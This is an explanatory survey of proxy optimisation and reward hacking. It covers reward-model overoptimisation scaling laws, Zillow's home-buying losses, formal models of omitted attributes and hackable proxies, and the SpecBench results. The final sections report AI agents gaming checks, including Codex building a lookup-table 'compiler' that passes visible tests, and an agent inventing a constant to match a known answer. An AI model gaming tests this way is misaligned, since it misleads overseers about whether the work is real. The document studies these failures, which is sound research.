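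Answer length can illustrate two of these failures. Longer answers may be better up to a few paragraphs but not at 20 pages, so picking a 20-page answer for its length is an extremal failure. Informative answers may also tend to be long, but padding a poor answer does not make it informative, so padding it to raise its score is a causal failure.

### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true utility changes as a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) replaced human raters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward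 models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, which uses the proxy's score as a training signal.

The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score, the fitted curves are

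best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on when the decline began. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance.

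Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failures, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on true utility, so answers with large errors also tend to be bad.

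The experiment treats the gold model's score as the measure of what is good, so the curves leave out any gap between people's ratings and what they want. The language models also belonged to the GPT-3 series, which is far weaker than current systems. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for that exact formula is weak. Wang and colleagues add that overoptimisation can begin before training has gone through the data once.

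*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the score comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In one run, researchers trained a model on medical questions and tested it on questions from a different source. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one after repeating the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that rule, going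 from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the peak gain by only about 40 per cent. The exact rule remains uncertain, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests. Under either rule, each further comparison adds less than the one before.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, a US property company, used algorithms to value homes, bought them and tried to resell them at a profit. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, and the company expected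 another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth.

Selection could explain some of this. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* argues that Zillow's method virtually guaranteed that it would buy the homes it had overvalued most. Even if its valuations were right on average, Zillow would overpay for most of the homes it bought, because owners would be likely to accept offers that were too high and could sell elsewhere if offers were too low. Owners also know about faults that an algorithm may miss, such as a damp cellar.

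Economists call this adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school case study, presents it as one possible reason for the failure. Adverse selection goes beyond the basic optimiser's curse because better-informed sellers do much of the selecting.

Zillow gave a different explanation, that home prices had been far less predictable than it expected. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes the housing economist Ali Wolf as saying that "COVID broke our models". If a forecast is too high for every home, a company will overpay even for homes it picks at random, so the overpayment would not be a selection effect.

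Fortune (2021) reported that Bank of America had found that Zillow bought many homes near the top of the market. In the bank's sample, Zillow first listed homes for on average 5 per cent more than it had paid, then cut those prices by about 6 per cent. The bank expected an average loss of 2 per cent if the homes sold at the reduced prices. Fortune wrote that the reason for the bad purchases was still unclear.

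Zillow may also have chosen to pay more. The software company Statsig quotes a news report saying that Zillow had changed its algorithms to make higher offers, and that many owners accepted just as price growth slowed. A lack of capacity to renovate and resell homes then delayed some sales.

Comparing Zillow with its competitor Opendoor also doesn't settle the cause. Statsig points out that Opendoor reported a successful quarter while Zillow was losing money, which suggests that Zillow made mistakes of its own. But a year later Opendoor wrote down its unsold homes by $573 million. *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that this was nearly the same amount per home as Zillow's write-down. The similarity makes a market-wide cause more plausible, but selection could also have hurt both companies, because both bought from owners who could refuse a low offer.

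Selection plausibly contributed to Zillow's losses, but none of these accounts separates its share from that of other possible causes. Zillow could estimate the effect of selection by comparing its valuations with later sale prices, both for the homes it bought and for similar homes whose owners refused its offers. A market-wide forecasting error would affect both groups about equally, while selection would make the overestimate larger among the homes Zillow bought.

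## What happens to the things a utility function leaves out

A score can be accurate about everything it measures and still lead to a bad result because it leaves out something that matters. If a courier company's formula counts minutes and fuel but not drivers' rest, recording minutes and fuel more accurately will not protect the drivers' breaks, which compete with deliveries for the same time.

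In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled this competition for resources mathematically to work out when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm.

### A model with omitted attributes

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True utility rises whenever one number rises and the others stay the same.

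A state is feasible only if the resources it requires are within a fixed limit. Raising any attribute requires more resources, so once the optimiser has used all that are available, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound. Drivers' rest, for example, cannot fall below zero minutes.

The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and increases whenever one of them increases. The optimiser starts from the current state and moves through feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value. If there is no highest value, the proxy grows without limit. These are the model's only assumptions about the search, so its results hold for any method that meets them.

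### Why omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds

In the feasible state with the highest proxy score, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score. This would free part of the budget, because every attribute uses some of it. The optimiser could then use the freed budget to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and the score would rise, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest possible.

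The proof relies on a shared budget and on a proxy that always rewards more of what it measures. If the courier company's formula gave no further credit once parcels arrived within an hour, the program might gain nothing by cutting the last few minutes of a break. If an attribute used none of the budget, lowering it would free none of the budget for anything else. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, wrote that these assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and that a casual reader could miss this.

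However, the attributes in the proxy need not matter to anyone. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof therefore covers proxies that people choose only because they tend to correlate with the goal. Suppose people care about x, but the proxy counts only y, because the two have usually risen together. If both draw on the same budget, fully optimising the proxy raises y as far as possible and lowers x to its minimum. This is one explanation for why a correlation can disappear when a proxy is optimised.

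Pushing an omitted attribute to its lower bound can be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x that the optimiser gives up makes room for one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. If both lower bounds are 0, maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises true utility.

### A worked example: content recommendation

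Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that ranks posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. The proxy includes only revenue and quality of engagement.

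Suppose each attribute has a lower bound of 0 and the service starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 90, so a little of the budget is unused. True utility is 18 and the proxy score is 6. The table shows one path the optimiser could take.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
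| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20, the highest value of any feasible state, and then falls to 14.1. True utility drops below its starting value of 18 only when the proxy score passes about 13.4, or 94 per cent of its maximum. The final step is especially wasteful because diversity and well-being each lose one point, while revenue and engagement quality each gain only 0.07.

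The turning point depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call each attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra true utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the extra cost. Here a small increase adds the same utility whichever attribute it goes to, but its cost is proportional to the attribute's current level s, so the sensitivity is 1/(2s). At the start this is 1/6 for the two attributes in the proxy and 1/12 for the two outside it, so moving resources into the proxy's attributes raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and from then on moving more resources the same way lowers true utility.

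Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have avoided the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their version of the example with every possible pair in the proxy, and true utility eventually fell below its starting value each time. The service is invented, so these calculations cannot show how closely real engagement ranking follows the same curve.

### When the model guarantees harm

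Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a general condition under which an incomplete proxy must do harm. Their condition concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true utility and fit within the budget, ignoring the lower bounds. For every level, this set must be compact, which here means that it has a limit in every direction and includes its own edges. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must exceed the budget or make the world bad.

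The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily low true utility when optimised. For any level of true utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves true utility at or below that level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound.

The argument that compactness leads to harm builds on the earlier proof. Compactness ensures that one of the states at or above the chosen level of true utility has the highest proxy score among them. If an omitted attribute can still fall from that state, the optimiser can trade a little of it for a proxy score higher than that of any of those states. An optimiser that pursues the highest score must therefore end up below the chosen level.

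Neth raises two objections. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if lower bounds are low enough, and in practice they may not be. He gives an example with two attributes, such as happiness and beauty, in which true utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Both have a lower bound of 0, and the budget allows any state for which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has both attributes at about 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Fully optimising x leads to about (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. True utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the optimiser starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), so the incomplete proxy helps in the second case. The compactness condition holds in both cases because it does not depend on where the optimiser starts.

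Small changes in a lower bound can reverse the result. If y could fall to −1, optimising x from (2, 2) would end with a true utility of about 3.29, which is a loss. In the recommendation example, a rule that kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above would limit the damage. The optimiser would end at about (5.8, 5.8, 4, 4), with a true utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1. But someone would have to measure diversity and well-being to enforce such a rule.

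Neth's second objection is that the condition excludes any true utility function with a lowest possible value. If there is such a value, every state within the budget has at least that value. The set of these states extends downward without limit, so it is not compact. Yet an incomplete proxy can clearly do harm even when utility has a lowest value.

To show this, Neth rescales true utility in the same two-attribute example with an S-shaped curve, which keeps it between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state is still the balanced one, and optimising the proxy still leads to the corner where y is 0, but the compactness condition now fails. The condition therefore seems to miss the cause of the harm, because it depends on the numbers assigned to the outcomes and not just on their order.

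### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. For both, he starts from the result that full optimisation lowers every omitted attribute to its minimum, and then asks whether such a state could be good.

Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. A state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum then cannot be the best one, so fully optimising the proxy always yields less true utility than was possible, though it may still improve on the starting point. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance wherever it starts, including at (2, 2), where optimising x increases true utility.

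A stronger condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Full optimisation must then leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

The recommendation example satisfies Actual Balance. If diversity is 0, the other three attributes can add up to at most 17.3, less than the starting utility of 18, so revenue, engagement and well-being cannot make up for losing diversity altogether. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), which matches what happens to true utility.

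Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If the service started at (3, 3, 5, 5), true utility would be 16, and the condition would fail because a state with no diversity could improve on that. But the optimiser would also push well-being to 0, so true utility would still fall, to 14.1.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced. His example is a university department that counts publications. It might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make up for it. This seems right for an organisation that already works fairly well. Where things are already bad, as at (2, 2), even a crude proxy may be an improvement.

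Both conditions also require less precision about values than compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

The size of the loss also matters. Neth distinguishes the loss relative to the best feasible state from the loss relative to the starting point, which are 5.9 and 3.9 in the recommendation example. The first figure is the most that is worth giving up to find and optimise true utility instead, if the sacrifice can be measured in the same units.

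### Including every attribute with the wrong weights

A utility function that includes everything that matters, but weighs it only roughly, can still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off differently from true utility. Such a proxy always leads to an efficient state, meaning one in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, so it does not waste resources. But they proved that for every efficient state, including the worst, some proxy of this kind leads there or arbitrarily close.

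One example is a program that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customers' satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. But depending on the exchange rate between the two, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The result shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely they are. In the recommendation example, moderately wrong weights do much less harm than leaving something out. The table shows where full optimisation ends when revenue and engagement quality each have a weight of 1.

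| Weight on diversity and on well-being | Final true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 20 |
| 0.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 |
| 0 (omitted) | 14.1 |

Setting a weight to half its correct value lowers true utility by only 1 point, whereas leaving the attributes out lowers it by 5.9. A rough weight is therefore well worth including here if someone can measure the attribute.

Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to make decisions by maximising a utility function. A broad function that covers everything that matters is too complicated to write down and use, while optimising a narrow, usable one eventually does harm under plausible conditions. He thinks this affects cost-benefit analysis and policies that aim only at economic growth, as well as AI. AI systems could do more harm because developers apply a great deal of optimisation pressure and may deploy one system very widely.

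Neth argues that decision theory does not solve this problem. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency rules, such as preferring a to c if they prefer a to b and b to c, acts as if they were maximising some utility function, even if they never write it down. But these rules do not limit what the function values, so a machine could follow all of them and still pursue something terrible. To avoid this, it would have to learn people's preferences, which Neth considers no easier than building a good proxy.

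### Updating the proxy as the state changes

All these results assume that the proxy stays the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered what happens if people can change it. They began with a simpler repair, in which the optimiser must leave every omitted attribute as it is. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the recommendation service could then spend the unused budget on revenue and engagement quality, and would stop at a true utility of 19.5, which is an improvement but less than the best possible.

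Holding attributes constant can do harm when the world changes. The NeurIPS reviews give the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. A machine required to hold the tree's height constant would have to keep cutting it.

In the second repair, people review the state at regular intervals and either switch the optimiser off or choose a new proxy that covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility then rises whenever the proxy score does, as long as the state stays close to where it was when people chose the proxy. The optimiser must therefore change the world slowly relative to how often people review it.

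The optimiser must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as the gain in the proxy requires. Without that assumption, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two repairs leads all the way to the best state. At each review, people choose a proxy made up of the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds everything else constant. In the recommendation example, it could go as follows:

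1. The first proxy covers revenue, at 3, and diversity, at 6. The optimiser moves both to 5.24, and true utility rises from 18 to 19.49.
2. The second covers engagement quality, at 3, and well-being, at 6. Both move to 4.74, and true utility reaches 19.97.
3. The third covers revenue and engagement quality, which both move to 5.
4. The fourth covers diversity and well-being, which also move to 5, and true utility reaches 20.

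No single proxy in this sequence covers more than two attributes, yet together they reach the optimum.

Neth replies that the method needs the measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how true utility responds to each attribute in order to calculate sensitivities. The optimiser must be able to track the omitted attributes in order to hold them constant. One of the NeurIPS reviewers similarly argued that if designers knew the true utility function, they could use it as the objective. They would also have to know the cost function, which is hard to obtain in a complex environment.

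This objection is decisive for attributes that nobody can measure, but it has less force for those that are only hard to measure. A recommendation service could not survey its users' well-being before each of a million rankings, but it might do so twice a year and adjust the proxy afterwards. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. He suggests stopping the optimisation when things get worse, which requires people to know only whether true utility is rising or falling.

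Designers may also have good reason to leave an objective incomplete at first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with business contracts in which both sides leave terms open because they expect to know more later. In their view, errors in a reward function are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

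### Employees who neglect unmeasured tasks

Economists had studied a similar competition among an employee's tasks long before this. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, argued that so many employers pay fixed wages, even when they have good measures of output, because a bonus affects how employees divide their attention as well as how hard they work. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing, which the tests do not cover.

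In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, which tests can measure, and into higher-order thinking, which they cannot. If the teacher does some of both and does not mind financial risk, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

bonus = v₁ − d × v₂.

Here v₁ is the value of a little more effort on teaching basic skills, v₂ is the value of a little more effort on teaching thinking, and d is the amount of effort on thinking that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If v₂ is twice v₁ and d is one half, the best bonus is zero. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach thinking, d would be negative and the best bonus would be higher than v₁.

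Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of this care, and every hour spent on care is an hour not spent on speed. Any bonus for finishing early then moves all the builder's effort to speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed price. Under a bonus, effort on the unmeasured task falls to its minimum for the same reason that an omitted attribute does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Both compete for a limited resource and bring no reward.

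A fixed price works because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks. An optimiser guided only by its score has no such willingness, so if every plan scored the same, it would have no basis for choosing among them. If the reward were the only term in the function, reducing it would not help either, because that would only rescale the scores.

Weakening one reward can help when the utility function has other terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car, whose designers can reward speed reliably but can reward cooperation with other drivers only roughly. The designers may need to reward speed less for the cooperation reward to have much effect.

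Employers can also divide the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it can be best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another the hard-to-measure tasks. Similarly, an optimiser could be used only for the parts of a job that its score covers well. This works if those parts are separate from the rest, but an optimiser that shares a budget with the other tasks could still use it up.

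The evidence on whether employees behave as the theory predicts is mixed. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, gave workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check quality. Workers gave up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Alubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, found in laboratory and field experiments that paying by the piece can raise both quantity and quality compared with a fixed wage.

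People fill gaps in their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward does not depend on the vase. A person hired to do the same job would walk around it. Their contract carries implied terms from law and custom, and if they broke the vase they might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on such outside norms. A fixed rule against disturbing things would not be enough, because a broken vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment.

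### What the model omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results describe where full optimisation ends, so they don't show how soon harm begins. In the recommendation example, an optimiser that stopped at a proxy score of 12 would have done more good than harm. Neth notes that predicting the timing would require much stronger assumptions about the optimiser's path. An optimiser that jumped straight to the highest score would skip the beneficial stage.

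The model also leaves out uncertainty. Neth sketches an extension in which each number stands for the expected level of an attribute. This would preserve the results, but it would not account for any concern about how the attributes vary together, such as whether revenue and well-being are likely to collapse at the same time.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat both the environment and the true objective as unknown in advance. In their model, a designer can convey only limited information about what is good, and a highly capable agent then learns the environment and optimises the resulting proxy. They define a catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing about its environment, such as a robot with an untrained control system. That robot would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A very capable robot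 pursuing an almost arbitrary goal could rearrange the world in ways people would find terrible.

Under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results, which matches the rise and fall in the recommendation example. But this conclusion assumes that pursuing an unrelated goal competently is much worse than acting in ignorance, which is more plausible for an agent with wide powers than for one that only ranks videos.

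Finally, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only the optimiser changes the world. In practice, other people's actions or a natural disaster may also lower true utility. These can keep an omitted attribute from reaching its minimum, or push the world into a state where a proxy that used to work no longer does. They also make harm harder to trace. If community well-being falls after a change to the ranking formula, the formula may be responsible, or it may have helped while something else did more harm.

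## How optimisers raise the measured score without doing the task

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The researchers had assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

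The boat could score more by circling the lagoon because the targets there kept reappearing. If a course had 40 equally valuable targets, a boat that hit each one once would score less than a boat that circled the lagoon 14 times and hit three targets per lap. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent earns points for reaching a better position and loses the same number for going back, so returning to its starting point earns nothing overall.

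Other scores can be gamed because they rest on a limited number of observations. Suppose someone tests a sorting program on 20 lists. A program that stores the 20 correct answers and returns an empty list for everything else will pass every test, but it cannot sort. More tests would only make the stored table longer. Whether an optimiser produces such a table depends on whether its search can reach one and on how hard it is to find a program that actually sorts.

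An agent can use a partial clue to the answer to pass a check without doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to calculate a code after viewing an image and knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It invented a constant that made its calculation produce those characters, and the automatic checker accepted the result.

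### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies leave room for such behaviour. They compare policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Let U(p) be the average proxy score of policy p and V(p) its average true utility. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies p and q for which

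U(q) > U(p) and V(q) < V(p).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the measured score while lowering true utility. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table gives the value of each room in that order.

| True value | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
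| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The unscored kitchen is worth no more than one scored room |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to the kitchen, worth 3 |

Leaving things out is therefore safe here only if they matter no more, all together, than any single thing that the proxy includes.

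Even this limited safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, the first proxy in the table ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and has a true utility of 1. A robot that cleans the whole house on a random 40 per cent of days, and nothing on the others, has an average score of 0.8 and an average true utility of 1.2. Switching from the random policy to the attic-only policy raises the score but lowers true utility, so the proxy is now hackable.

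The same construction works for almost any proxy. Cleaning only the attic earns half of the highest possible proxy score but only a third of the highest possible true utility. A robot that cleans everything with a probability between a third and a half, and otherwise does nothing, has a higher true utility than the attic-only robot but a lower proxy score. To rule out such cases, each policy must be the same fraction of the way from the lowest to the highest value on both measures. Over all policies, an unhackable proxy must therefore either rank policies as true utility does or give them all the same score.

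This simple argument works only if the robot can make one random choice and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose afresh in each situation. The result also holds for any set that contains a policy and all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. The policies that come close to the highest proxy score form one such set, so considering only the policies that a good optimiser might find does not avoid the problem.

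The result weakens when the system has only a finite number of policies. If at least two of them lead to different behaviour, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from true utility without giving them all the same score. Gradually changing the weights in the true utility function produces such a proxy at the point where two policies tie, just before they would swap places. A finite set need not contain intermediate policies that would turn this tie into a reversal. The theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and designers who cannot write down true utility have no direct way to check whether theirs is one.

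A hackable proxy may still work well. The definition counts every change of policy that raises the score but lowers the true utility, however small the effects or however unlikely the optimiser is to find it. It also counts policies with a low score and a high true utility, which seldom cause trouble. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and note that developers had usually avoided hacking in practice. But because learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, they recommend using them only to train a system in a controlled setting, then checking the system before deployment.

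### Comparison with ordinary behaviour

A definition of reward hacking that covers nearly every proxy cannot separate reasonable proxies from absurd ones. Defining it as any case where optimising a function lowers true utility has the same problem, because this would include optimising the negative of true utility, which nobody would choose as a proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A function is a proxy if it correlates positively with true utility across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a system optimised for the proxy achieves less true utility than the base policy.

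Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition of reward hacking on the simulation in which Pan and colleagues rewarded cars for a high average speed and some cars learned to block a highway ramp. Under the base policy, in which cars drive as people do, high speeds go with short commutes, so speed qualifies as a proxy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic provides no evidence about whether high average speed still goes with short commutes when cars do. Optimising speed made the penalty for long commutes about 25 times as large as under the base policy. In the other four environments they studied, the proxies were also correlated with true utility, and optimising them also reduced true utility below the base policy's level.

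A positive correlation between proxy and true utility is not a reliable sign of safety, even if it lasts through training. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and again when the proxy score was highest, using 30 runs each time. It fell but usually stayed positive, even in cases of reward hacking. The correlation compares runs of the same system, so it can stay positive when the higher-scoring runs are the less harmful ones, even if the system does more harm overall than another system would.

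The definition also depends on the choice of base policy. A coding agent may begin with an almost empty program that does nothing useful. If that program is the baseline, a fraudulent program that passes the tests and does nothing else is no worse than the baseline, so writing it would not count as reward hacking.

### SpecBench and the gap between two sets of tests

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, measures reward hacking by comparing a coding agent's scores on tests it can see with its scores on hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range in size from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to the kernel, or core, of an operating system. The researchers' own solutions take about 1,500 lines of code for the parser and about 110,000 for the kernel.

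For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. It then revises its program over many steps. The researchers score the result on an average of 93 held-out tests. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might require all three in a single query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the researchers' own solutions pass both sets of tests. The measure of reward hacking is

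gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents tested in about 2,000 runs included OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. Visible scores were close to the maximum in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible scores were on average 43 to 48 percentage points higher than its held-out scores under all three search rules.

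Gaps were larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in code size. At that rate, it would grow by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. But code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

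The most blatant case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and looked up the output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search rule discarded this compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

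More search did not reliably remove the gap. Typical gaps stayed above zero throughout, and the worst ones often grew. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a similar result. Agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each piece on its own, and the real test was whether the new code sped up the training of whole AI models. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

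Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks a signal to guide it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

The four researchers work at Weco AI, which develops search agents, and three of them helped create AIDE, one of the search rules they tested. They therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, but their results were unfavourable to AIDE, which was the rule that chose the lookup table over the working compiler.

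### Gaming or honest mistakes

A gap between the pass rates on single-feature and multi-feature tests does not prove that an agent gamed the tests. Suppose an honest programmer gets each feature right 95 per cent of the time, and errors in different features are independent. The programmer will pass about 95 per cent of single-feature tests but only 77 per cent of tests that need five features. This 18-point gap grows as tests need more features.

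Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. The researchers say this was not deliberate, but it still produced a 65-point gap on their measure, two-thirds as large as the lookup table's.

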